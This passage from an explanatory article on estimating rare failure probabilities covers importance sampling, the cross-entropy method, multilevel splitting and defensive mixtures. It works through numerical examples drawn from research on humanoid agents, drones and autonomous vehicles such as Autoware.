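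### Why the weighted average is right

Write p(x) for the probability of condition x under the operating distribution and q(x) for its probability under the proposal distribution. If a given condition always produces the same result, the failure probability P is a sum over all conditions:

P = Σ p(x)·1{g(x) ≤ 0}

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) does not change the sum:

P = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·1{g(x) ≤ 0}

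In this form, P is an average over conditions drawn from q. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight w(x). The tester therefore draws n cases from q, runs them and computes

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·1{g(xᵢ) ≤ 0}

Each term has an expected value of P whatever the proposal, because q(x) cancels. If the proposal makes a condition a hundred times more common, each occurrence gets a hundredth of the weight. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, although any single estimate may be far off. This only requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the system can fail, because a failure that the tester can never draw adds nothing to the sum.

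Suppose rain at night makes up 1% of a car's driving, and its obstacle detector fails in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand random tests produce one failure on average, and 37% of the time they produce none. A tester who runs all ten thousand in rain at night expects 100 failures. Those conditions are a hundred times as common in the tests as on the road, so each failure is given a weight of 0.01. The estimate is then 100 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000. The number of failures typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100) from one set of tests to the next, so the relative error is about 10%. By the 100/p rule, random testing would need a million cases to get the same relative error.

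As with the runway detector, the estimate depends on the assumed operating distribution. If rain at night really makes up 2% of driving, the failure probability is twice the estimate. More tests in rain at night would not reveal the mistake, and the 10% error does not include it.

### The best proposal distribution

In the rain example 99% of the tests still pass, so there is room for a better proposal. If the same condition always gives the same result, the best one is the operating distribution restricted to the failures, which *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) writes in this form:

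q*(x) = p(x)·1{g(x) ≤ 0} / P

Every test drawn from q* is a failure, and every weight p(x)/q*(x) equals P, so a single test would give P exactly. Testers cannot use q* directly, because its formula contains P, the number they want to find. It is still a useful target, because a good proposal should draw mostly failures, in the same proportions as in service.

Many systems are less predictable. A robot that starts from the same pose twice may fall once and stand once, because of sensor noise or other chance events that the tester does not control. Let f(x) be the chance of failure from condition x. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best proposal is then proportional to

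p(x)·√f(x)

The variance of the estimate depends on q through the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x). The tester minimizes this sum by choosing q so that adding a little probability to any condition would reduce the sum by the same amount. This happens when p(x)²f(x)/q(x)² is the same for all conditions, so q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). When results are certain, f(x) is either 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

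It may seem more natural to use f(x) itself, which would again draw conditions in proportion to the failures they cause. A change to the rain example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the detector also fails in 1 in 10,000 cases of all other driving. Rain at night and everything else now contribute almost equally to a failure probability of 1.99 in 10,000. A tester could divide a million tests in three ways:

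| Proposal | Share of tests in rain at night | Expected failures there | Expected failures elsewhere | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x), random testing | 1% | 100 | 99 | 7.1% |
| Proportional to p(x)·f(x) | 50% | 5,025 | 50 | 7.1% |
| Proportional to p(x)·√f(x) | 9% | 917 | 91 | 5.5% |

The second proposal collects far more failures in rain at night than necessary, while half of the total is estimated from about 50 failures in other conditions. It is no more precise than random testing, and this holds whenever every condition has some chance of failure. The square-root rule balances testing across conditions better, and random testing would need about 1.7 million cases to match its precision.

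*Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) derives the best sampling density for simulators with random outcomes, and calls the lowest possible variance the "oracle variance". Reaching it would require knowing f(x) in advance, so practical methods must approximate the best density from test results.

### Approaching failure in stages

The cross-entropy method chooses a proposal from a convenient family, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean. It picks the one closest to the best possible proposal, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For normal distributions, the chosen proposal's mean is the average of the failures, with each failure weighted by how often it occurs in service.

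There may be no failures to average at first, so the method starts with near failures. Suppose a drone loses control in gusts more than 4 standard deviations above the average, which occur on about 1 flight in 31,600. Each flight log records how close the drone came to losing control, and stronger gusts bring it closer.

The tester first simulates 1,000 flights with gusts from the operating distribution. The worst tenth have gusts above 1.28 standard deviations, with an average of 1.76, which becomes the mean of the next proposal. In the second batch of 1,000, the worst tenth lie above about 3.04 and have a weighted average of 3.32. With 3.32 as the mean, about a quarter of the third batch are real failures, with a weighted average of 4.23. With 4.23 as the mean, about 59% of the final batch of 1,000 fail, and the weighted estimate from that batch has a relative error of about 7%. Random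 testing would need about 7 million tests to be as precise, compared with 4,000 across the four batches.

When the simulator's outcomes are random, one run gives little information about how dangerous a condition is. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) therefore uses an estimator that allows several runs of each condition.

Multilevel splitting also uses near failures, but it copies the runs that get closer to failure instead of changing the distribution. Suppose a car hits the one in front in 1 of every 10,000 drives. Before it does, the gap between them must fall below 20 metres, then 10, then 5, then to zero. Suppose also that each stage happens in a tenth of the drives that reached the one before. The tester simulates 1,000 drives, and about 100 reach the 20-metre stage. The simulator makes ten copies of each from that moment and continues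 them with fresh random events. About 100 of these 1,000 copies reach 10 metres, and the tester copies those in turn. The estimated crash probability is the product of the four fractions, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. The estimate needs no importance weights, because every copy continues under the operating distribution.

If all the copies behaved independently, the relative error would be about 19% after 4,000 runs, 3,000 of which start partway through a drive. The real error is larger because copies of the same drive tend to resemble each other. Random testing would need about 280,000 complete drives to reach a relative error of 19%. *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation* (2019) describes a related method that starts from a known distribution and approaches the best proposal distribution in a sequence of steps.

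Both methods have to rank the tests that passed, so they need a graded score of how close each test came to failure. If the log records only "pass" or "fail", all the passes tie, and the tester cannot identify a worst tenth for fitting a new proposal or an intermediate stage at which to copy a run. The first batch would then have to be large enough to contain real failures, and the tester wanted to avoid running that many tests.

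### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with a simulated humanoid that falls about once in 110,000 episodes. They recorded only whether it fell, which they defined as its head dropping below 0.7 metres. The lowest head height in each episode might have served as a graded score, but they did not use it. They estimated that using the cross-entropy method to fit a proposal to this agent's own falls would take significantly more than the 300,000 episodes used to train the agent.

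The agent had fallen much more often earlier in its training, and Uesato and colleagues used those falls to train a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the chance of a fall. Its inputs are the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions at the time. They used only the last 200,000 episodes of the agent's training, leaving out the beginning, when it failed very frequently.

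This can work even though the final agent is much more reliable than its predecessors. If it falls a thousandth as often from every pose, the ranking of the poses stays the same, and so does the proposal, because the constant factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The predictor has to get the relative danger of different poses right, and weaker agents provide many more falls to learn that from.

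The researchers also tested agents that drove a simulated racing car. Twelve numbers define the shape of each track, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The typical driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes.

The first task was to find one failure as fast as possible. The search drew 10,000 starting poses (or 1,000 tracks) from the operating distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this with a new set until the agent failed. The second task was to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

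| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure probability, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure probability, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

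The search figures are medians over five agents, so the reductions differ slightly from the ratios of the rows above them. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours of computing time with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The search also needed fewer episodes when it had more poses to choose from. The median fell from 173 episodes with 1,000 poses to 33 with 10,000 and 11 with 100,000.

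A simpler method did surprisingly well on the humanoid. It reran the starting poses that had caused falls in training, most recent first, and typically found a failure in about 10,000 episodes. However, one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all of those poses but still failed from others. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the old tracks could occur under the operating distribution, and none caused a crash.

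To estimate the failure probability, Uesato and colleagues draw a starting condition from the operating distribution and keep it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is now the predicted failure chance. A condition with a predicted chance of 1% has a 10% chance of being kept, and one with a predicted chance of 0.01% has a 1% chance. If the predictions are right, the kept conditions follow the square-root proposal exactly. Rejecting a condition takes almost no computation, because only the predictor has to run. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as the predicted chance is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

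The gain is much smaller for estimation than for search, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in proportion, while a search can stop at the most dangerous pose it finds. The precision is also modest. For an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, an estimate within a factor of three could be anywhere from 1 in 330,000 to about 1 in 37,000. To check the estimates, the researchers measured the true rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and a developer who could run that many would not need importance sampling.

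Even rough estimates can help developers choose between models. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so a developer who took the latest version could have ended up with a worse one.

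The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough when those failures are unrelated. As a partial safeguard, they suggest also running random tests and using the estimate from those tests if they find at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone, but it offers little protection against a new kind of failure that is too rare for random tests to find.

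### Weighting a whole drive

The humanoid tester controls only how each episode begins. In traffic, danger often arises later, from what other drivers do, so the proposal has to change their behaviour along the way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write the weight of a drive as a product with one factor for each time step:

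w = [p(u₁|s₁)/q(u₁|s₁)] × [p(u₂|s₂)/q(u₂|s₂)] × …

Here s is the state of the traffic at that step, such as the position and speed of every vehicle, and u is what the surrounding vehicles do next.

Long products make the weights very uneven. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulate a 20-second overtaking manoeuvre with 201 time steps and more than 1,400 variables. Suppose the altered behaviour raises the average squared weight by 5% at each of 200 steps. Over the whole manoeuvre, it rises by a factor of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so a few drives can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this growth in variance is why most earlier importance-sampling tests covered only short scenes with few vehicles.

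The solution is to leave the traffic's behaviour unchanged at nearly every step, since the factor is exactly 1 wherever q equals p. At each step, the simulator that Liu and colleagues describe gives every surrounding vehicle a criticality score. To compute the score, it multiplies the chance that a human driver would make each possible manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the test car, then adds up the products. If any score is above zero, the simulator makes the vehicle with the highest score drive more aggressively, while the others drive normally.

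Suppose human drivers would cut in at a given moment once in 10,000 times, and the simulator raises this to once in ten. If the vehicle cuts in, the drive gets a factor of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If it doesn't, the drive gets a factor of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. The test car is a black box, so the crash chances in the scores have to come from a stand-in driver model.

### Dense reinforcement learning

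Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when the vehicles around a test car should make dangerous manoeuvres (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*). They used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, rewarding good outcomes. The useful outcomes for this network are crashes and near misses with the test car, which are so rare that ordinary training provides almost no signal.

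Their method edits the recorded drives before the network learns from them. It removes the uncritical states, in which nothing the surrounding vehicles could do is likely to cause a crash, and joins the critical states on either side. If only 10 of a drive's 200 steps are critical, the edited drive has 10 steps. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to a simpler form of reinforcement learning. They describe how the reward for a crash passes back along the shortened chain to the decisions that led to it.

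Liu and Feng show when uncritical samples can be left out of training without biasing the result. In each round of training, the computer estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network, by averaging over many samples. If the uncritical samples contribute zero on average, leaving them out removes their random fluctuations without changing the expected gradient. Under a further independence assumption, the variance of the estimate falls at least in proportion to the share of critical samples. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance falls to a millionth of its original value or less.

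The hard part is deciding which samples are critical. Liu and Feng warn that the critical data must include near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on both successes and failures. Even when a drive ends in a crash, the uneventful part before the first dangerous manoeuvre should be removed. These cuts apply only to training, and the crash rate is still calculated from complete drives with their importance weights.

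Feng and colleagues tried the method in simulation and then with a real car at two test tracks, a highway track at the American Center for Mobility and an urban one at Mcity, a University of Michigan facility. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Augmented reality surrounded it with virtual traffic, so a dangerous manoeuvre by another vehicle put nobody at risk. The team reported that the method evaluated safety 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in natural traffic. Michigan Engineering (2023) expected it to make testing much cheaper, and *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator that uses the method, gives the same range.

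With a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times, the 275 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the test vehicle would drive those miles among simulated drivers, so they could replace road miles only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

Other tests have shown much smaller gains. Yang and colleagues estimated crash rates for three simulated cars during overtaking, using a blend of three stand-in drivers to decide which manoeuvres were dangerous. For one car, importance sampling needed 4.46 million runs, 28 times fewer than the 123 million needed in natural traffic. Adjusting the blend to suit the car, with the help of dense reinforcement learning, reduced this to 2.78 million. Across the three cars, the adjusted blend needed 43 to 46 times fewer runs than natural traffic. The gain depends on how rare crashes are and on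 how well the stand-in predicts the test car's weak points. With a single stand-in that drove more cautiously than the test car, the estimate failed to converge to the true crash rate.

### A thousand times the human crash rate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent use of the approach and tests the latest version of Autoware. The researchers first built a simulation of Mcity with realistic human drivers. The simulated drivers sometimes make mistakes, such as briefly failing to notice a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often each mistake occurs until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

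Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps among these drivers, and importance sampling made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

A system that crashes this often is fairly easy to measure. By the 100/p rule, estimating its crash rate to within 10% would take about 33,000 miles of ordinary driving in the simulator, compared with about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works on cars that are nearly safe enough to release.

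The laps also exposed faults the researchers had not set out to test. At one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering vehicle and then became stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a tester with a fixed list of scenarios could easily miss. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In other laps, Autoware had the right of way and did not yield to aggressive drivers merging into its path, so it hit them.

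Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of all surrounding vehicles, bypassing its detection software, so the crash rate includes no crashes caused by missed obstacles. The importance weights correct only for the difference between the aggressive traffic and the simulated normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimate is wrong, just as it would be if it assumed that rain at night made up 1% of driving when the true share was 2%.

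## When is a low failure estimate wrong without showing it?

Importance sampling counts a failure only if the proposal distribution produces it. In the rain example, the tester ran all 10,000 tests in rain at night because the detector failed nowhere else. Suppose instead that the detector also misses obstacles when a low sun shines straight into the camera. This second failure mode (a group of failures with a common cause) occurs in 3 of every 10,000 cases of everyday driving, compared with 1 in 10,000 for rain at night.

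The true failure probability is therefore 4 in 10,000. None of the tests takes place in low sun, so the tester still sees about 100 failures, estimates 1 in 10,000 and reports a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. Another 10,000 tests in rain at night would narrow the interval around the same wrong number. Ten thousand random tests would have given a much rougher estimate, with a relative error of about 50%, but would have had a 95% chance of including at least one low-sun failure.

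A cautious tester might move 1,000 of the tests to ordinary driving. Each of these has a 3 in 10,000 chance of hitting a low-sun failure, so all 1,000 miss that mode with probability

(1 − 0.0003)^1,000 = 74%

If all 1,000 pass, the 3/p rule shows only that failures in ordinary driving are rarer than about 3 in 1,000. This limit is ten times the real rate of low-sun failures.

If one of the 1,000 tests does hit a low-sun failure, the estimate jumps. Ordinary driving now gets a tenth of the tests, so a failure there has a weight of 10 and adds 10 in 10,000 to the estimate. The tester gets an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 three times out of four, and 11 in 10,000 or more the rest of the time. The average over many repetitions is 4 in 10,000, so the method is unbiased, but no single set of tests gives an estimate close to that average.

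Targeted tests sharpen the estimate for failure modes that the tester already knows. To show that unknown modes together cause fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, the tester needs either about 30,000 random tests without such a failure or an assumption about where the system cannot fail. The assumption may be reasonable, but the reported interval does not account for the chance that it is false.

### Failures that the proposal almost never draws

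The original proposal in the rain example gave low sun no chance, but a proposal that gives every condition some chance can produce an estimate that is just as wrong. The drone in the earlier example lost control in gusts more than 4 standard deviations above average, which occur on about 1 flight in 31,600. Its final proposal had a mean of 4.23. Suppose the drone also loses control when the wind drops more than 3.5 standard deviations below average, and its logs don't show this. Such lulls occur on about 1 flight in 4,300, so the true failure probability is about 1 in 3,800.

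The proposal draws a lull of that size about once in 190 trillion tests. A failure caused by such a lull would have a weight of at least 20 billion. A batch of 1,000 tests that included it would give an estimated failure probability of at least 20 million, although no probability can exceed 1. In practice, the tester sees only gust failures and reports a failure probability of 1 in 31,600, with a relative error of 7%.

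*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for failure regions on opposite sides of a normal distribution. If the proposal covers only one region, any practical number of tests gives an estimate close to the probability of that region alone. The true relative error grows exponentially as failures get rarer, but the error the tester calculates from the results very probably looks acceptable.

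They also measured the effect on an artificial problem with two conditions and a known answer. The cross-entropy method, using a single normal distribution as its proposal, gave estimates about 50% too low, with a reported relative error mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A proposal made of two normal distributions worked well.

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a simpler case that shows the cause. A system fails if either of two independent conditions exceeds 6 standard deviations. The two kinds of failure are equally likely, but the cross-entropy method moves its single normal distribution towards one of them, so it estimates about half the true failure probability. Owen recommends giving each failure mode "that we know of" its own part of the proposal distribution.

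### What the weights can reveal

Testers have several checks for unreliable weights. The commonest is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of tests when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when a single test has nearly all the weight. Owen's example is a software project of ten tasks with random durations. The project takes 18 days on average, and Owen estimates the chance that it takes more than 70. Owen first simulated 10,000 projects with the average length of every task quadrupled. One of them had 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 4.9. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and ran 200,000 simulations. This raised the effective sample size to about 7,470 and gave an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 1%.

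A very small effective sample size is a reason to examine the proposal, but a large one is weak reassurance. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the formula ignores which tests failed and where the tests lie. In the rain example with no ordinary driving, every test has the same weight of 0.01, so the effective sample size is the maximum of 10,000 even though three quarters of the failure probability is missing. For failure probabilities, the paper suggests a version that uses only the weights of the failures. It would give 100 here, which matches the 10% relative error for rain at night but still does not account for failures in low sun.

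The observed variance of the results has a similar weakness. Choi and Glynn (2025) explain in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that, with a poor proposal, a tester may collect many failures of moderate weight before drawing any of the failures that are most common in service, which have huge weights. Until the tester has run enough tests, the estimate approximates the probability of only part of the failure region. The tester needs roughly e^D tests, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the distribution of real failures, but can't calculate D without already knowing that distribution.

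Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a small observed variance is not a reliable signal to stop testing. For any tolerance, they find a single number of tests, the same for every problem, by which the observed variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance. Some problems need far more tests than that for an accurate estimate. The number in the proof is astronomically large, so the theorem shows a problem in principle, but they also give an example in which the observed error is misleading throughout a run of a million samples.

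As an alternative, they propose distrusting the estimate until the largest weight is a small share of the total, for example below 1%. They also show how this check can fail. Suppose a million conditions are equally likely in testing, but one of them makes up half of real use. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 tests never draw that condition. If they miss it, every condition they do draw has a weight of about one half, so the largest share is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate passes the check even though half of real use was never tested.

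The average weight would reveal the problem in that case. If the proposal covers the whole operating distribution, the weights have an expected average of 1. Here they average one half, because the tests omit half of real use. In the rain example they average 0.01, because the tests represent 1% of driving. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) uses the expected average of 1 to improve some estimates.

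Even the best possible proposal gives a low average, equal to the tiny failure probability, so a low average is not in itself a mistake. The average shows how much of real use the estimate counts as free of failures. In the rain example that is 99% of driving, and the tester needs a separate reason to believe that no failures occur there.

### Keeping some ordinary tests

The usual remedy for extreme weights is to mix the operating distribution into the proposal. Hesterberg calls this a defensive mixture. A share λ of the tests comes from the operating distribution and the rest from the targeted one:

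q(x) = λp(x) + (1 − λ)q₀(x)

Since q(x) is never less than λp(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The thousand ordinary tests in the rain example correspond to λ = 0.1 and a maximum weight of 10. For the drone, the same λ would reduce the weight of a lull failure from 20 billion to 10.

Running some ordinary tests leaves fewer tests for the known failure mode, but the loss of accuracy can be small. In one experiment, Hesterberg used 40 draws to estimate both the probability of the 1% upper tail of a normal distribution and the distribution's average. The proposal distribution targeted only the tail. The table gives the mean squared errors over 2,000 repetitions, with the tail probability measured in percentage points.

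| Share of draws from the operating distribution | Error for the tail probability | Error for the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 16.4 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.031 |
| All (random testing) | 2.475 | 0.025 |

Making a tenth of the draws ordinary ones raised the error for the tail by about 10% but reduced the error for the average more than a hundredfold. This mixing matters when one set of tests has to support several safety claims, because a proposal designed for one constraint can be nearly useless for another.

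A mixture limits how much one large weight can distort the estimate, but it does little to find unknown failures. If 100 of the drone's 1,000 tests are ordinary flights, there is only a 2% chance that any of those 100 will include a lull failure.

Running the full set of random tests in parallel, as Uesato and colleagues suggest, gives more protection and takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone. In the rain example, 10,000 random tests would produce four failures on average, three of them in low sun. A tester who waits for three failures before trusting the random estimate would see fewer than three 24% of the time and keep the wrong estimate. Checking the cause of each failure works better, because a single failure in low sun disproves the assumption that the detector fails only in rain at night. The random tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one such failure.

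### Overstating the risk on purpose

A failure predictor can also leave dangerous conditions with too few tests. Suppose one of the humanoid's starting poses has a real failure chance of 1% but a predicted chance of one in a million. Under the square-root rule, the tester then keeps that pose 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, and any failure from it gets a hundred times the intended weight. With a limited number of tests, the estimate is usually too low.

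Uesato and colleagues expect their predictors to overestimate the chance of failure, which is the safer error, because the predictors learn from weaker agents that fail more often. For the humanoid, they also chose a predictor that compares each pose with similar ones from training and predicts a higher chance of failure for unfamiliar poses. That choice doesn't help if a familiar pose has become dangerous for a new reason.

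Their method also lets the tester replace the square root with a smaller power. With a fourth root, the tester would keep the misjudged pose 3% of the time, compared with 32% if the prediction were right, so the pose would get a tenth of its intended tests instead of a hundredth. Moss and colleagues add a similar margin when they sample the predicted failure region, raising each predicted failure chance by a tenth of the surrogate's standard deviation. Both adjustments lead to more tests on conditions that are actually safe.

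### Reporting an upper bound

A tester can also report an upper bound instead of a best estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for defensive mixtures. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is no higher than

m + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

Here m is the weighted estimate, V is the observed variance of the weighted results, n is the number of tests and W is the maximum weight, 1/λ. A missing failure mode may still make the observed variance too small. The last term allows for this because it depends only on n, W and the chosen confidence.

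The allowance makes the bound much higher. In the rain example, with 1,000 ordinary tests, no low-sun failure among them and 95% confidence, the estimate contributes 1 in 10,000, the variance term 0.3 in 10,000 and the last term 86 in 10,000, for a total of about 87 in 10,000. This bound is valid because it is above the true failure rate of 4 in 10,000, but it is more than twenty times that rate. Ten thousand random tests with the expected four failures would give a bound of about 9 in 10,000 by the exact binomial method. Targeting produces a better bound only when there are enough tests to make the last term small.

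Dietrich and colleagues found that their bound approached the true value faster than the bound from random testing did in a simulated cruise-control system. The gain was slight for a simulated quadrotor, where a million tests gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from random testing and a true value of about 0.0137. They targeted only 15% of the tests because the surrogate had missed some of the failures.

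Arief and colleagues obtain bounds for much rarer failures by adding the assumption that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. They call this orthogonal monotonicity. For example, if a car passes at one combination of speed and rain, it also passes at every lower speed in lighter rain. They run a first batch of tests, treat a condition as safe only if it is no more extreme in any respect than one that passed, and count all other conditions as failures. These include every real failure, so their total probability is an upper bound on the probability of failure.

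The region's jagged outline makes its probability slow to estimate, so a neural network smooths the outline while keeping all the possible failures inside. The method then finds the most likely point in each part of the region and centres a normal distribution there, so that the proposal covers the whole region. This step assumes that the conditions follow a normal distribution, although Arief and colleagues expect it to extend to some other distributions.

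On their artificial problem, the bounds always contained the true value, even though the first batch came from the cross-entropy version, whose own estimates were 50% too low. They also simulated a car following another car whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds. The jagged outline needed 5,644 normal distributions and the smoothed one needed 42. They calculate that about 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million, while random simulation would take 3.7 months. The guarantee does not strictly apply to the car-following problem, which they describe as only close to monotone.

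The monotonicity assumption would also have hidden the pocket of failures at rain intensities between 0.30 and 0.31. After a pass at 0.5, the tester would count the whole pocket as safe, and the resulting "upper bound" could be lower than the true failure probability. Low sun causes the same problem if the tester varies only rain and speed, because the detector fails on a clear evening despite passing in heavy rain.

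### Errors that more tests cannot cure

Even a valid bound applies only to the operating distribution and the simulator that the tester used. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* lists both among the conditions of the guarantee. The article is by DNV, an assurance company that took part in the study by Dietrich and colleagues.

If rain at night makes up 2% of driving instead of 1%, its contribution to the failure probability doubles to 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000, which is far outside the reported interval of 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. The true total, which includes low sun, rises from 4 to about 5 in 10,000.

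Correcting the share takes no new tests. The tester changes each weight from 0.01 to 0.02 and adds up the same failures again. A tester who knows only that the share lies between 0.5% and 2% can report a range of 0.5 to 2 in 10,000 for this failure mode, before allowing for sampling error. Owen and Hesterberg both recommend reusing one set of tests for several distributions in this way. Reweighting works less well for larger changes. If the average of a normally distributed condition moves by one standard deviation, the effective sample size of a set of random tests falls to 37% of the number of tests. A move of two standard deviations reduces it to about 2%.

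Changing the weights cannot correct an unfaithful simulator. In their cruise-control study, Dietrich and colleagues started with a set of speeds and distances that should be safe if the following car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. When they reduced the braking to 3 metres per second squared, about 0.8% of those starting points led to a collision. More runs with the stronger brakes would not have revealed these collisions.

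Targeted testing makes it practical to check a simulator's failure rate under rare conditions. Suppose the simulated detector fails in 1% of cases in rain at night, but the real one fails in 3%. In 300 real tests under those conditions, the tester would expect nine failures, compared with three if the simulator were accurate. Rejecting the simulator after seven or more failures would catch the error about 80% of the time, and would reject an accurate simulator only about 3% of the time. Finding 300 such cases in ordinary driving would require collecting about 30,000 cases.

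The check covers only conditions that the tester thought to try on the road. If the simulator does not reproduce glare, failures caused by low sun will not appear even in millions of random simulated drives, and the tester can find them only by testing a real camera in low sun.

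## Does a guarantee survive when the test cases were chosen along the way?

The 3/p rule and the usual confidence intervals assume that the tester decided before the first test how to draw the cases and how many to run. If the results influence either decision, the interval can be wrong even though every result is correct.

Suppose a detector misses exactly 1% of obstacles, and a tester wants to claim that it misses fewer. A tester who plans 299 tests and makes the claim only if the detector passes them all has a 5% chance of making the false claim. If the detector misses once, the tester might extend the plan to 473 tests, and after a second miss to 628. These are the correct numbers for plans that allow one miss and two misses. Each of the three plans has a 5% error rate if the tester fixes it in advance, but moving from one to the next gives the tester three chances to make the false claim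 and raises the error rate to 9.3%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues warn in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that a tester who keeps checking the p-value (the chance of results at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true) is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

Choosing each test case based on earlier results causes a different error. Suppose a pool of 10,000 images includes 1,000 taken at dusk, and the detector fails on 10% of the dusk images and none of the others. The failure rate for the pool is 1%. A tester who notices early failures at dusk and uses 400 of 500 tests on dusk images will see about 40 failures and report a rate of 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 11%. If the tester instead wrongly suspects night images and tests mostly those, the reported rate will be far too low.

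### Weighting by the chance of selection

Importance weights correct for this kind of imbalance when the proposal distribution is fixed. They can also correct for it when the distribution changes after every result, as long as the tester draws each case at random and records its probability of selection. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derived the weights for training data and found that leaving the bias uncorrected can help neural networks. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) applied the weights to test data, where the bias only does harm.

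Suppose the pool has N cases and the tester will label M of them, which here means finding out whether the system passes or fails. Let q be the probability with which the tester drew the m-th case from those still unlabelled, and let r be 1 if that case was a failure and 0 if it was a pass. The estimated failure rate is

estimate = (1/M) Σ vₘ·rₘ

vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)·qₘ) − 1]

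With N − m + 1 cases left, a purely random draw would give each case a probability of 1/(N − m + 1), making the second bracket zero and the weight 1. The first bracket adjusts for the tester never labeling the same case twice.

In the dusk example, the tester gives dusk images 80% of the selection probability at every step. The weight of a dusk image falls from about 0.17 for the first to about 0.08 for the last, because fewer dusk images remain. The other images get weights between 4.3 and 4.7. The 40 failures at dusk together count as about 5 failures, which is 1% of 500 tests.

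As in ordinary importance sampling, weights cannot correct for failures that the tester can never draw, so every remaining case must have some chance of selection at every step. This rules out bisection and the straddle rule, which always pick the single best candidate, leaving every other case with zero probability. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum probability to keep the weights from becoming too large. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) does the same by drawing a small share of the cases at random, as in a defensive mixture.

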